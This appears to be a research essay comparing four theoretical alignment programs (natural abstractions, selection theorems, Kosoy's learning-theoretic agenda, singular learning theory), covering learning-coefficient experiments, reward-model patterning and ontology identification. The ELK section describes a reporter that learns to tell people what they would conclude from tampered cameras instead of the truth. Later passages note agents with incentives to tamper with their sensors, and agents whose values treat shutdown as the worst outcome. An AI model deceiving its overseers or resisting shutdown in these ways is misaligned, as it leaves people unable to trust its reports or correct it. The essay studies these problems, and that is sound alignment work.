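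This work and a follow-up study by George Wang and colleagues found that such a network learns in stages, which are marked by changes in the estimated LLC. It first learns pairs of words that often occur together, then longer phrases, then more complicated patterns such as nested brackets and repetition. The network develops an induction circuit to continue repeated phrases. If "the cat" has appeared earlier and the text now reads "the", one head finds what followed "the" last time and predicts "cat".

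In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues calculated the LLC while varying the parameters of only one part of the network, such as a single head. They used this refined LLC to track heads as they specialised and to distinguish heads that did different jobs.

Carroll and colleagues found something closer to the switch from A to B in the worked example. They trained transformers to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the input. The networks first approached a solution that worked for new relationships, then moved to one that memorised the relationships in the training data and had a higher estimated LLC. The switch matched the free-energy formula, but it made the networks worse at generalising, so developers won't always want the more accurate and more complex solution.

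All these networks learned from fixed data, but a reinforcement learning agent partly creates its own data, because its actions determine what it sees. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues called this a further challenge, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to cover it.

They replace loss with a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward. To judge a new policy from experience that an older one gathered, they reweight each episode. If the old policy had a 10% chance of producing an episode and the new one has a 30% chance, the episode counts three times. They prove that a version of the free-energy formula still holds under certain technical conditions. The formula predicts that agents start with simple, high-regret policies and move on to complex, low-regret ones.

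They tested this with an agent that had to find cheese on a grid. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Then it began heading for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose.

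In the middle phase, the agent would look fully competent if it were tested only with the cheese in the corner. The experiment clearly illustrates the theory, but an agent trained on a small grid is very different from the agents that companies now train.

### Tracing behaviour to data

The LLC is a single number for a solution or a component, so it doesn't reveal which data produced the structure. For this, researchers use susceptibilities, which measure how something about the network would respond to a small change in the data. Let φ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on an exam, let ℓ be the loss on one training example, and let L be the average loss over all the training data. The susceptibility is

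χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, across parameter settings sampled near the trained solution.

Suppose φ is the loss on a French exam and the example is a French sentence. If the sampled settings that do unusually well on the sentence also tend to do well on the exam, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. Giving the sentence more weight in training would favour those settings, so the exam loss should fall. Researchers can estimate this effect for every training example from one set of samples, without retraining the network.

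A closely related quantity, the Bayesian influence function, is useful for data attribution, which means finding the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Older influence functions require researchers to invert the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. Inverting it takes a great deal of computation in a large network, and a singular model's Hessian has no ordinary inverse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that the Bayesian version needs only the samples.

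*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies the method to two image networks and to Pythia language models, and includes retraining experiments that check its predictions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) studies how influence changes as a network passes through the stages of learning. It starts with a toy model, where researchers could check a prediction by removing one example and retraining, and then moves to Pythia.

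Susceptibilities can also help people interpret a network. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups pieces of text by how different parts of a language model respond to them. Wang and Murfet report that half of the groups found in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters match features that sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability method, had found in a model with 70 million. This is some evidence that both methods detect real structure.

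### Choosing data to get a structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope the program will eventually give people two abilities, which they call learning to read and learning to write. Reading means inferring from a network's internal structure how it will behave in new situations. Writing means choosing training data that will produce the structure people want. Wang and Murfet call writing "patterning" and attempt it by running the susceptibility calculation in reverse. They specify the change they want in the network and solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

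Wang and Murfet first tried this with the 3-million-parameter transformer. They used susceptibilities to identify the pieces of text most closely connected with the induction circuit. They then retrained the network with those pieces given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, four times at each weighting. The circuit hardly formed at zero weight, and it formed sooner with extra weight. Networks with the normal weighting usually had one induction head, while those with four times the weight often had three.

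Their second experiment used the bracket task to try to control which rule a network learned. They looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other, because training should then favor the rule whose LLC rose less. On the original data, 100 retrained networks classified an average of 31% of strings like ))(( correctly, so most had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These raised the LLC of the nesting rule, and all 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count.

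Another set of strings was supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule. The average rose to 50%, as predicted, but the new data lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the calculation is accurate only for very small changes in the data, and that theirs were too large.

In both cases, the two rules classify the added strings identically. This is encouraging because it means researchers could influence how a network would handle unfamiliar cases without training it on those cases. But they already knew both rules and had trained networks of each kind to measure.

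### Larger models

In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who now work at an organization called Resolution, applied the method to a practical problem with reward models. These models score a language model's answers during training, and they tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on about 74,500 pairs of answers. They then calculated a new weight for each pair and retrained the model on the reweighted data.

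Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test questions where the wrong answer was longer or more formatted, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the correct answer was, and hardly changed where the two answers had the same style. The model therefore relied less on style, but it hadn't become better at judging content.

The method also had a serious side effect. The benchmark includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, for which a full answer should be preferred to a refusal. On the easiest comparisons of this kind, accuracy dropped by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The method had reduced these pairs to about a quarter of their normal weight on average. Restoring the normal weight removed about two-thirds of the damage and preserved the improvement on misleading styles. This is probably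 the best demonstration so far that the method can be used to find out why a model misbehaves, as well as to change what it does.

The measurements took about 2,000 hours on modern graphics processors. A rival method that needs no retraining has achieved a similar improvement, although on a different model. However, Wang and colleagues could reuse their weights, which raised accuracy on misleading styles by 13.6 points on a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family with no new measurements. The gain was only 2.8 points on a model from a different family.

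The susceptibility calculation is valid for small changes to the weights, but Wang and colleagues changed them so much that about 5% became negative. For the pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They say that the method's success with such large changes is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theory.

The method also needs a benchmark that measures the fault, and developers who have one can often fix the fault by ordinary means. For example, another group reached state-of-the-art resistance to these style biases by selecting 26 million good training pairs from a pool of 40 million. The argument in *You Are What You Eat* is mainly about faults that tests miss, but patterning hasn't yet corrected one that researchers didn't already know how to measure.

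### Which links remain conjectural

The link from data to the loss landscape is the best established, since the loss is defined as an average over the data. The covariance formula gives the exact effect of a very small change in the data on the Bayesian learner, but it is only a guide for the larger changes people would want to make in practice.

The link from the landscape to the learning process is much less certain. The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner that weighs every parameter setting at once. Developers use stochastic gradient descent, which follows a single path, repeatedly measuring the loss on a small batch of data and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Wang and Murfet say the match between the two is a hypothesis, not a theorem. The results on stages, cheese and brackets support it, but they come from small networks.

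Critics outside the program have raised a related problem. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility describes an average over settings near the current one, not what the network does when its training continues. The paper adds that the framework doesn't address whether repeated training runs from the same point would respond in the same way.

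*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes singular learning theory as one of several approaches to a basic mechanics of learning, and predicts that they will share tools. If the Bayesian picture is a poor guide to gradient descent, one of the other approaches might provide the missing explanation. Murfet and Hoogland could then be right about which problem comes first even if they are wrong about the mathematics needed to solve it.

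The step from learning to structure depends on a hypothesis called structural Bayesianism, which holds that the landscape around a solution reflects the algorithm the network uses. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B. They removed or altered components, observed the effect, and identified 26 that work together to match brackets. They then compared this finding with the geometry of all 144 components in the network.

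In the finished model, components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's overall curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in its importance. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the component's curvature was compared with the typical importance of all the components, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. Curvature could help show when a model is changing, but it is much less useful for identifying which component is responsible. The study covered only one model and one artificial task.

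The last link connects structure to behaviour in new situations. In the bracket task, anyone who knows which rule a network uses can predict its answer to ))(( . But large networks probably contain mixtures of partial rules and rough shortcuts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the mathematics connecting such structure to generalisation, and researchers disagree about how much of it singular learning theory can explain.

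## What each program postpones, and what its authors say of the others

Each of the four programs leaves some hard steps for later and sets aside something that other researchers worry about, so none is a complete plan for alignment. In the table, entries marked "inferred" are based on what the researchers choose to work on, and the other entries are based on what they have written or said.

| Program | First problem | What a solution should unlock | What it postpones | What it treats as no problem |
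|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | Which concepts different minds share, and why | Interpretability that keeps working in new situations; a better account of agency | Choosing an alignment target and redirecting the AI towards it | Concepts that are only approximate, if the approximation never breaks down |
| Selection theorems (Wentworth) | Which internal structures selection favours | The format of human values; what to look for inside networks | Theorems about modules, until someone defines a module properly | Starting without a finished theory of ideal agents (inferred) |
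| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | A general mathematical theory of agents | Proofs about many alignment methods | Detailed design of a method, then building it | Expected utility |
| Singular learning theory (Murfet, Timaeus) | How structure in data becomes structure in a network | Telling robust learned structure from fragile | The exact payoff for alignment; a general account of inductive bias | Starting without a definition of agency (inferred) |

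Kosoy postpones applications the longest. She has a candidate alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI would infer its user's goals and pursue them more capably than the user can. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she gives it second priority until the theory of agents is much more advanced, and puts building a real system last. She doesn't think the program's value depends on this method, because she expects the theory to help people analyse rival methods too.

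Wentworth counts applications as part of the theoretical work. In his original plan, he expects most of the effort to understand will go into making theory work in practice, because if a theory doesn't work, people are still confused. He thinks applying theory is very hard only the first few times. For example, once engineers had one working field-effect transistor, they could build other devices without much new theory.

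Murfet is less sure what the application will be. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan asked him how the theory would help prevent a catastrophe. Murfet answered that developers who align a network through its training data need to know which patterns it learns deeply and which it would lose when circumstances change. He thought the theory could eventually measure this, but found it hard to say exactly how that would help.

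Wentworth leaves for later the redirecting of an AI's search towards a new target, which is risky if that step turns out to be the hardest. A reader of *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025) thinks it could be about as hard as building a new mind, because values are probably spread throughout a mind and tangled up with its understanding. The reader asks what small edit to a person's brain would make them permanently pursue a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Another reader replies that people can easily work out what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that these plans aren't much worse than their usual ones. That suggests planning ability can be separated from goals for a few minutes at a time. But an AI's new goal would have to last while the AI kept learning, and a theory of concepts doesn't show that it would.

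### What Kosoy and Wentworth set aside

Kosoy lists expected utility under the heading "nonproblem". She thinks the common attacks on single assumptions of coherence theorems, such as completeness, miss the point, because she treats the theorems as evidence that the model is useful and doesn't expect a watertight proof. She does accept departures from the standard model that came out of work on concrete problems, such as quantilization, where an agent picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its options instead of taking the best one. Infra-Bayesianism is another, though she points out that it still amounts to expected utility in a game against an adversary.

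She also argues that anyone working on alignment already assumes that people have goals, since an AI can be "safe" or "good" only relative to somebody's values. The assumption may be only roughly true, but it can still be useful, just as astronomers can talk sensibly about the sun's centre of mass though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

Wentworth's main counterexample, described on AXRP, is a financial market. Suppose two traders hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares between them. One always keeps 75% of her wealth in Apple and 25% in Google, and the other does the reverse. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left her with five-sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no smooth utility function over those holdings can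 explain both prices.

The market example only partly meets Kosoy's demand for a concrete problem that expected utility can't handle, because each trader may still maximise expected utility and Kosoy studies groups of agents separately. It would be a more serious problem for her if a single person or trained network were more like the market than like a trader. She has considered that people might consist of several agents. She starts with the simplest model and changes it only once researchers understand it well and can see that it fails, whereas Wentworth changes the theory as soon as a real system doesn't fit it.

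Wentworth sets aside a worry many people have, that the world is too intricate for clean concepts and so any part of a network researchers examine will always respond to several unrelated things. He used to agree, but in his 2023 plan he blames these mixed responses on badly chosen units, and he accepts small errors in a concept. Biology helped change his mind. Random mutations can easily connect almost any gene to any other, yet real gene networks don't look random and have a lot of structure that people can understand.

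He also gives mutual information as an example of a definition that holds up under heavy use. Engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio need more than zero correlation between the leak and those signals. If a signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell when the signal is 0. If the leak has zero mutual information with the signal, the eavesdropper can learn nothing about the signal from it, whatever analysis they use.

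The example shows that such definitions exist, but information is a mathematical concept, unlike most of what people value. Wentworth makes a similar distinction. He counts both agency and information as mathematical concepts, and thinks that physical concepts such as "water bottle" may also require a lot of data about our world.

Both researchers also give a low rank to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Kosoy doubts that it is a natural concept, so she expects it to be hard to formalise and build, though she thinks some weak versions might be feasible. Wentworth would be glad if it worked, but he aims at learning human values in full because he thinks researchers who aim at corrigibility can too easily overlook the hard problems and believe they have succeeded. A commenter on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) adds that he thought values were strictly harder, so a solution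 for values would also cover corrigibility.

Wentworth thinks that people could probably build an AI designed to have little impact on the world, but that it wouldn't do enough. If asked for a new material that takes enormous amounts of energy to produce, it would make as little of it as possible.

### Whether theory speeds up capabilities

Kosoy ranks deep learning theory low partly because academics already work on it, and she suggests a lower priority for one question in reinforcement learning theory for the same reason. Her other reason is the risk of making AI more capable, which she admits may also count against other parts of her agenda. She thinks other alignment researchers who work on deep learning theory should be especially well placed to do it and disciplined enough to keep some results to themselves.

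Murfet thinks the danger of theoretical work depends on whether AI progress is about to stall for lack of theory. If it is, a better understanding of how data shape networks could help people design better architectures and keep progress going. If engineers can reach dangerous capabilities without deep insight, a theorist adds little to the risk. In 2024 he believed progress in capabilities had required essentially no theory, while alignment might be impossible without it. He said he would reconsider if progress plateaued.

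This is a reasonable answer to Kosoy, but it depends on a forecast that Murfet isn't very confident in. A single theoretical result can explain many experiments, so he accepted that his judgement might look foolish within six months. He also thought it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

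### Ranking problems that all matter

People often ask Kosoy why a particular subproblem, such as AIXI's privileged viewpoint, is relevant to alignment. She answers with her dilemma, that if nobody understands some feature, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak and an AI that has it is probably unaligned. If she is right, every fundamental question about agency matters, and arguing about which matters more seems pointless.

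But researchers can postpone a problem even if they must eventually solve it. Kosoy's argument is about what people have to understand before they build a powerful AI, not the order in which they should learn it. Her low ranking of deep learning theory fits this reading, because she calls the subject relevant and gives other reasons for not working on it.

Kosoy sometimes doesn't know which problem depends on which. She would like to use learning theory to derive both ordinary game theory and the kind of cooperation that similar agents might achieve by reasoning alike. The second might build on the first, the two might be largely independent, or the first might be the wrong thing to look for. She recommends working on several problems at once, which makes sense when nobody knows the order.

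Kosoy's argument is compatible with a ranking, because problems that all matter can matter by different amounts. Suppose an AI has ten features that nobody understands. Nine of them each have a 10% chance of making it unaligned, the tenth has a 50% chance, and the chances are independent. The AI is then aligned with probability 0.9^9 × 0.5, or about 19%. Making the tenth feature safe would double this probability to about 39%, while making one of the others safe would raise it only to about 22%. However, it's hard to estimate such chances for a feature that nobody understands.

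Wentworth ranks problems by looking for robust bottlenecks, the ones that block many different routes. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he says he wants his work to still look worthwhile after his plans have failed. His example is someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, who couldn't know which design would work but would need fast prototypes and good ways to measure electric fields for almost any of them. The method is sensible, but the ranking depends on which routes Wentworth thinks of and whether he is right about what blocks them.

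Wentworth's interview with AXRP also weakens the claim that abstraction has to come first. He grants that people might be able to define agency without a general theory of concepts, as physicists did with force and pressure. But he expects that studying abstraction first would be much faster. With the older method, Claude Shannon, whom he calls a once-in-fifty-years genius, spent about ten years on information theory. Wentworth also thinks researchers have to work out agency, optimisation and world models more or less together, much as Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together to see how they were related.

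### What the researchers say of one another

Kosoy thinks more highly of singular learning theory than her ranking suggests. She considers Timaeus's agenda, developmental interpretability, one of the most interesting in alignment. Its researchers study how structure forms in a network during training, and she likes that they tackle deep learning directly and combine theory with experiments.

Kosoy's first reservation is about emphasis. Murfet and his colleagues made phase transitions, the jumps from one kind of solution to another, their central object of study. Kosoy would put generalisation at the centre, whether or not it involves jumps, because an alignment method has to generalise correctly to work. She also hopes a good enough theory would apply to people. Human values shape behaviour through learning, so the same theory might help an AI infer people's values from their behaviour.

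She also thinks the mathematics has two gaps. It describes ideal Bayesian learning, which takes far too much computation to carry out, so she would like a version for gradient descent or some other practical algorithm. It also covers singular models in general and doesn't explain what is special about the networks people use, such as transformers. She thinks singular learning theory would be the theory of deep learning if someone filled both gaps. Since she thinks so highly of a subject she has chosen not to prioritise, her ranking looks more like a division of labour than a disagreement about what matters.

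Wentworth also sees singular learning theory as a tool for his own work. In *The Plan 2025 Update* he credits it with the right mental picture of what it means for a network to learn something, although he recommends a video over reading much of the theory. A reader objected that the picture is incomplete because real training searches only near its current position. If a solution requires 30 on/off settings and nothing improves until all 30 are right, a blind search may need 2^30 attempts, or about a billion. If the settings instead form three groups of ten and each group helps by itself, the search needs at most 3 × 2^10, or about 3,000. Training might therefore find only one of two equally complex solutions. The reader hadn't worked out the mathematics properly, but the objection concerns the same gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent that worries Kosoy.

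Murfet did not at first think his own theory could help with alignment, and said so when Gietelink Oldenziel asked him. As a mathematician he could follow Kosoy's work, but it seemed far from statistical learning theory. He told Filan that it took him a while to appreciate the connections to alignment that others, including Wentworth, had seen.

Kosoy mentions selection theorems as related to the study of how agents form by accident, for example through evolution. She treats this study as one application of a theory that already provides a way to recognise agents and their goals. Wentworth hopes to use selection theorems to learn what agents and goals are.

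### Kosoy's starting point as Murfet's side project

Kosoy and Murfet most clearly reverse each other's order of problems. Near the start of her program, Kosoy looks for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and still allows fast planning. She thinks deep learning algorithms may already learn with roughly such a prior, so a theory of deep learning would be another way to find it. Murfet starts with deep learning. He told Filan that his work on which solutions a learner prefers had been "on the side" because his group was busy with other things.

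That side project is relevant to the prior Kosoy wants. Murfet and his student Will Troiani studied a Bayesian learner that chooses among programs for a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. In the easiest cases, the local learning coefficient is half the number of variables one must specify to get the right program, so the learner prefers short programs. When the machine can make mistakes, the learner also gives weight to whether a program still works after an error, so it may prefer a longer program that does to a shorter one that doesn't.

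Murfet suspects that something similar happens in neural networks, because some attention heads take over when another head fails. If he is right, a prior based only on description length, such as Solomonoff's, would poorly predict what networks learn, and Kosoy might need a different idea of simplicity. He warns that the Turing machine example isn't directly analogous to a neural network, and that nobody yet understands systematically which solutions gradient descent prefers.

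## Do all four programs depend on matching an AI's concepts to ours?

Kosoy and Murfet both want to know which hypotheses are simple for a learner. They also need to know whether the learner describes the world in the terms people use. People's goals are about things like trees and friends, and a network may represent these in a form that nobody recognises, or not at all. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts or variables it uses to model the world, and alignment researchers call the search for a match between an AI's ontology and ours "ontology identification".

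Researchers have used the name "ontology identification" for several different problems, and the four programs don't all depend on solving the same one. It looks like a prerequisite for all four because every program eventually has to deal with what an AI wants.

### The corridor, the ghosts and the vault

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers a machine whose programmers wrote its goal in terms of classical physics, such as keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the machine later adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, the goal no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. A machine whose goal depended only on its sensor readings, as AIXI's does, would never have one, but he thought people build machines to change the world rather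 than the readings.

De Blanc's solution was to translate each state of the new model back into the old one and then apply the original goal. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc looked for two translations, one from each model to the other, that would let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best translation matched the two right-hand ends, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It matched the new middle cell about equally to the old second and third cells.

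The half-and-half match does no harm here, but it would matter for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would value the new third cell at 0.496 and the new fourth cell at 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the programmers wanted it next to the right-hand end rather than third from the left. The old goal doesn't show which they wanted, because the same cell fit both descriptions in the old corridor. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

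The corridor involves only one agent, but in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asked how an AI could pursue the goals of a person whose world model differs from its own. Suppose an AI shows a woman pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of the worlds contain a massacre that the pictures don't reveal, and she ranks those worlds highly. In a few others she notices news reports of mass graves, and she ranks those low. The AI concludes that she wants massacres kept out of the news.

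The AI could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but she can't predict all their effects, and some actions may not fit her model of the world. A person who lived before modern biology could not have judged a proposal to edit genes. The AI could also watch her behaviour, but she may care about the happiness of people whom none of her choices affect, and then her choices won't reveal that she cares.

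She wants there to be no massacre, which is different from wanting to believe that there is none. But some of the things people care about may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but "the happiness of ghosts" may have no meaning in the AI's own, better model. Wentworth defined the pointers problem as finding what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in someone's model, and he called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time.

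The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem for trained networks. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs the security system of a vault with a diamond inside. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict what the cameras will show. ARC wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

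People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. Suppose they train the reporter on 10,000 of these. It might learn what *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls direct translation, and report what the predictor represents about the diamond. Or it might become a human simulator, and report what a person would conclude from the camera images. Both would get all 10,000 cases right. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when people most need the reporter.

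One kind of proposal in ARC's *ELK prize results* uses two worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, but a direct translator can tell them apart, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary when the images don't. A reporter could also vary its answers with something irrelevant, such as the thief's height, so the reward would still need a way to single out the diamond.

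### Translation, definition and location

These examples involve three problems. Translation means matching the variables of one world model to those of another when both models are available to inspect. De Blanc's corridor is a translation problem because he had written out both models in full. Definition means specifying what counts as success for a goal about things that nobody observes. The ghost example shows that this is hard even for an agent that never meets another mind. Location means finding the part of a trained network that represents a particular concept. The vault example requires both location and translation. ARC described translation as the core difficulty, but nobody can translate the predictor's model before finding it among the network's weights.

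Solving one of these problems can leave the others open. A perfect method of translation would not show where a network stores its model. An engineer who located the components that respond to the diamond might still not know whether they represent the diamond or its image. In a follow-up also titled *The Pointers Problem* (2021), Abram Demski similarly separated several issues that readers had conflated. He added that the discussion assumes designers want an AI to learn or receive people's values, which some approaches to alignment don't attempt. Wentworth likewise exempted AI that purely imitates people, although he thought it would have other problems.

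### Natural latents and the choice of observables

Wentworth's program mainly addresses translation. His theorem with Lorell gives a condition under which one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that an AI may learn from variables that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the two agents only need to make the same predictions about some part of the world, and may know different things about the rest.

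This helps, but somebody has to choose the part, and the result depends on that choice. In the vault example, suppose the two observables are the pictures from two cameras. If tampering always changes both pictures together, the quantity that connects them is whether the cameras display a diamond. That quantity can satisfy the natural-latent conditions very well and still be the wrong concept. To identify the diamond itself, at least one observable has to be something the tampering doesn't affect, such as the weight on the pedestal. Another commenter similarly worried that the method could run into the familiar problems of deception and of agents that manipulate their own signals.

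Demski doubts that a general method of translating between an AI's concepts and ours is what people need. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a user who distrusts this belief will distrust the plans that depend on it, even if the AI has the user's goals exactly right. Demski therefore wants an AI to learn which beliefs, as well as which goals, people would endorse on reflection. People sometimes value things that turn out not to exist, and he also wants the AI to learn which ways of handling such cases they would endorse. Wentworth agrees that the best solution would need this, but he still expects a general method to exist, provided it can report an error for concepts like ghosts instead of returning a false match.

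### Goals about computations

Kosoy has worked most on the definition part of the problem, which she calls value ontology. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she considers the obvious workaround of replacing whatever the agent cares about with the agent's best estimate of it from its observations. Suppose an agent cares about how many people in a village have malaria, and its observations fit two worlds equally well, one with no cases and one with 100. Its estimate is 50 in both worlds, so a proof that it does well according to the estimate doesn't show that it does well in the actual world. Estimates also depend on each agent's sensors, so they don't give a person and an AI a common quantity to have aligned preferences about.

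Kosoy and Appel's alternative, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), defines goals over the computations the universe runs. For example, an agent that cares about its own experiences cares about which inputs its program runs on. Such a goal can still apply under a different physics, because the same program could run in a world of particles or a world of fields.

The agent therefore has to work out which programs the universe runs, using a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. The transform starts from a joint belief about what every program would output and what state the physical world is in. The agent can be unsure about outputs because it doesn't have time to run every program.

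In a simple example, a single program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is green or red. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. The agent doesn't know the output and, as an infra-Bayesian, doesn't assign it a probability.

The transform attaches a set to each combination of an output and a lamp colour. The set contains the outputs that the physical world doesn't distinguish. If the set is {0, 1}, the world carries no information about the output, so the program hasn't run. If the set is {1}, the world has in effect recorded that the output is 1, so the program has run.

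Two conditions limit how the transform can spread probability over these combinations. First, the true output must belong to the attached set. Second, if we replace the output with another one, leave the lamp unchanged, and discard every case whose set doesn't contain the new output, the remaining probabilities must not exceed what the original belief allows for the new output.

Suppose the output is 1, so the lamp is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. To count a case as "not run", the agent must be able to replace the 1 with a 0 without changing the lamp. But an output of 0 allows green a probability of only 0.2. So at most 0.2 of the green cases, along with all 0.1 of the red ones, can count as "not run". The total is 0.3, and the program must therefore have run with probability at least 0.7. In general this minimum is the total variation distance between the two lamp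 distributions, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

½ × (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7

If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, the distance would be 0, and nothing would show that the program had run. If the lamp always displayed the output, the distance would be 1.

Finally, the agent discards the physical state and keeps only the outputs and the sets. Theories with quite different physics then have the same form, so one goal can apply to all of them. The construction needs infra-Bayesianism because an agent with ordinary probabilities for every output would conclude that almost every program is always running. For example, it makes little sense to ask whether the universe is computing 2 + 2 if you already know the answer.

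To define a goal about diamonds, someone would choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history that contains diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel didn't know how to extend this to a theory that involves chance. They suggest that human values might work similarly, with a "theory of people" implicit in the brain replacing the theory of physics.

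Even with that suggestion, somebody would still have to extract the theory of people from a person and express it as computations. When a commenter asked how the framework solves ontology identification, the reply was that it rests on the assertion that the computational description is the correct ontology, and uses tricks to translate other ontologies into it. This gives the definition problem a precise answer but leaves most of the translation problem and all of the location problem unsolved.

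### Why such an agent can't want a computation not to happen

The bridge transform can show for certain that a program is running, but not that it isn't, however closely the agent has looked at the world. This is because the program might be running in some detail that the agent hasn't noticed.

An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. Suppose its loss is 10 if the universe runs a simulation of terrible suffering and 0 if it doesn't. Even with no sign that the simulation is running, the agent can't rule it out, so it counts a loss of 10 either way and has no reason to prevent the simulation. Only preferences in which running more computations never increases the loss can affect what such an agent does. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

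In another example, an agent without memory cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst result and having both must be the best. If the loss is 10 for neither, 6 for red alone and 3 for green alone, the loss for both can be at most 3, so the agent can't dislike the red room enough to prefer the green room alone. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. This is awkward for safety, because people may need to shut such an agent down.

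People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle seems wrong for human values. Kosoy and Appel find it most plausible that people aren't perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an extension for agents who treat their own point of view as special. The formalism could also be wrong. One simple repair counts only the computations that must be running, but then the agent can no longer rely on a more detailed picture of the world to narrow its uncertainty, and Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage learning. They also suggest that an agent might rank death above the worst outcome because it can never be certain that there is no afterlife. They consider accepting the principle and its odd consequences the least plausible response.

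Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI with this flaw would usually still act well. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a worse future, but it would face only those options if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds and ignore the bad ones, because in their construction the best-off world determines the loss. They see little incentive for an AI to do this, and admit they may have overlooked other failures. I would not rely much on this argument, because the rare cases in which the AI's values are wrong involve extreme suffering.

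In a review about a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew still required accepting something philosophically strange. She kept the framework anyway as her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself. Her candidate alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, depends on the framework.

Kosoy has also sketched a definition that doesn't use physicalism. The user starts with a rough, incomplete model of the world, and the goal refers to the variables in that model. Every detailed hypothesis must refine the rough model and include a rule for determining the rough model's variables from its own. The AI would take on the user's starting beliefs as well as the goal, as Demski wants, and would do better than the user because it has different sensors and access to a computer. This suits a user whose rough model is vague but correct, but if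 the model is badly wrong, the true hypothesis may not refine it.

### Selection theorems and singular learning theory

Research on selection theorems deals with what a goal takes as its input, a question that comes before translation. If training produced agents whose goals referred only to their sensor readings, those goals would contain no hidden concept to translate, but the agents would have a reason to tamper with their sensors. If training produced agents whose goals referred to variables in their own models, as Wentworth believes human goals do, translation would be unavoidable.

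The theorems proved so far don't show which of these is right. Richens, Nayebi and their colleagues show that a capable agent's choices reveal the probabilities of moving between states, but the researchers choose the states in advance. An agent could pass every test even if its own model divides the world into quite different states.

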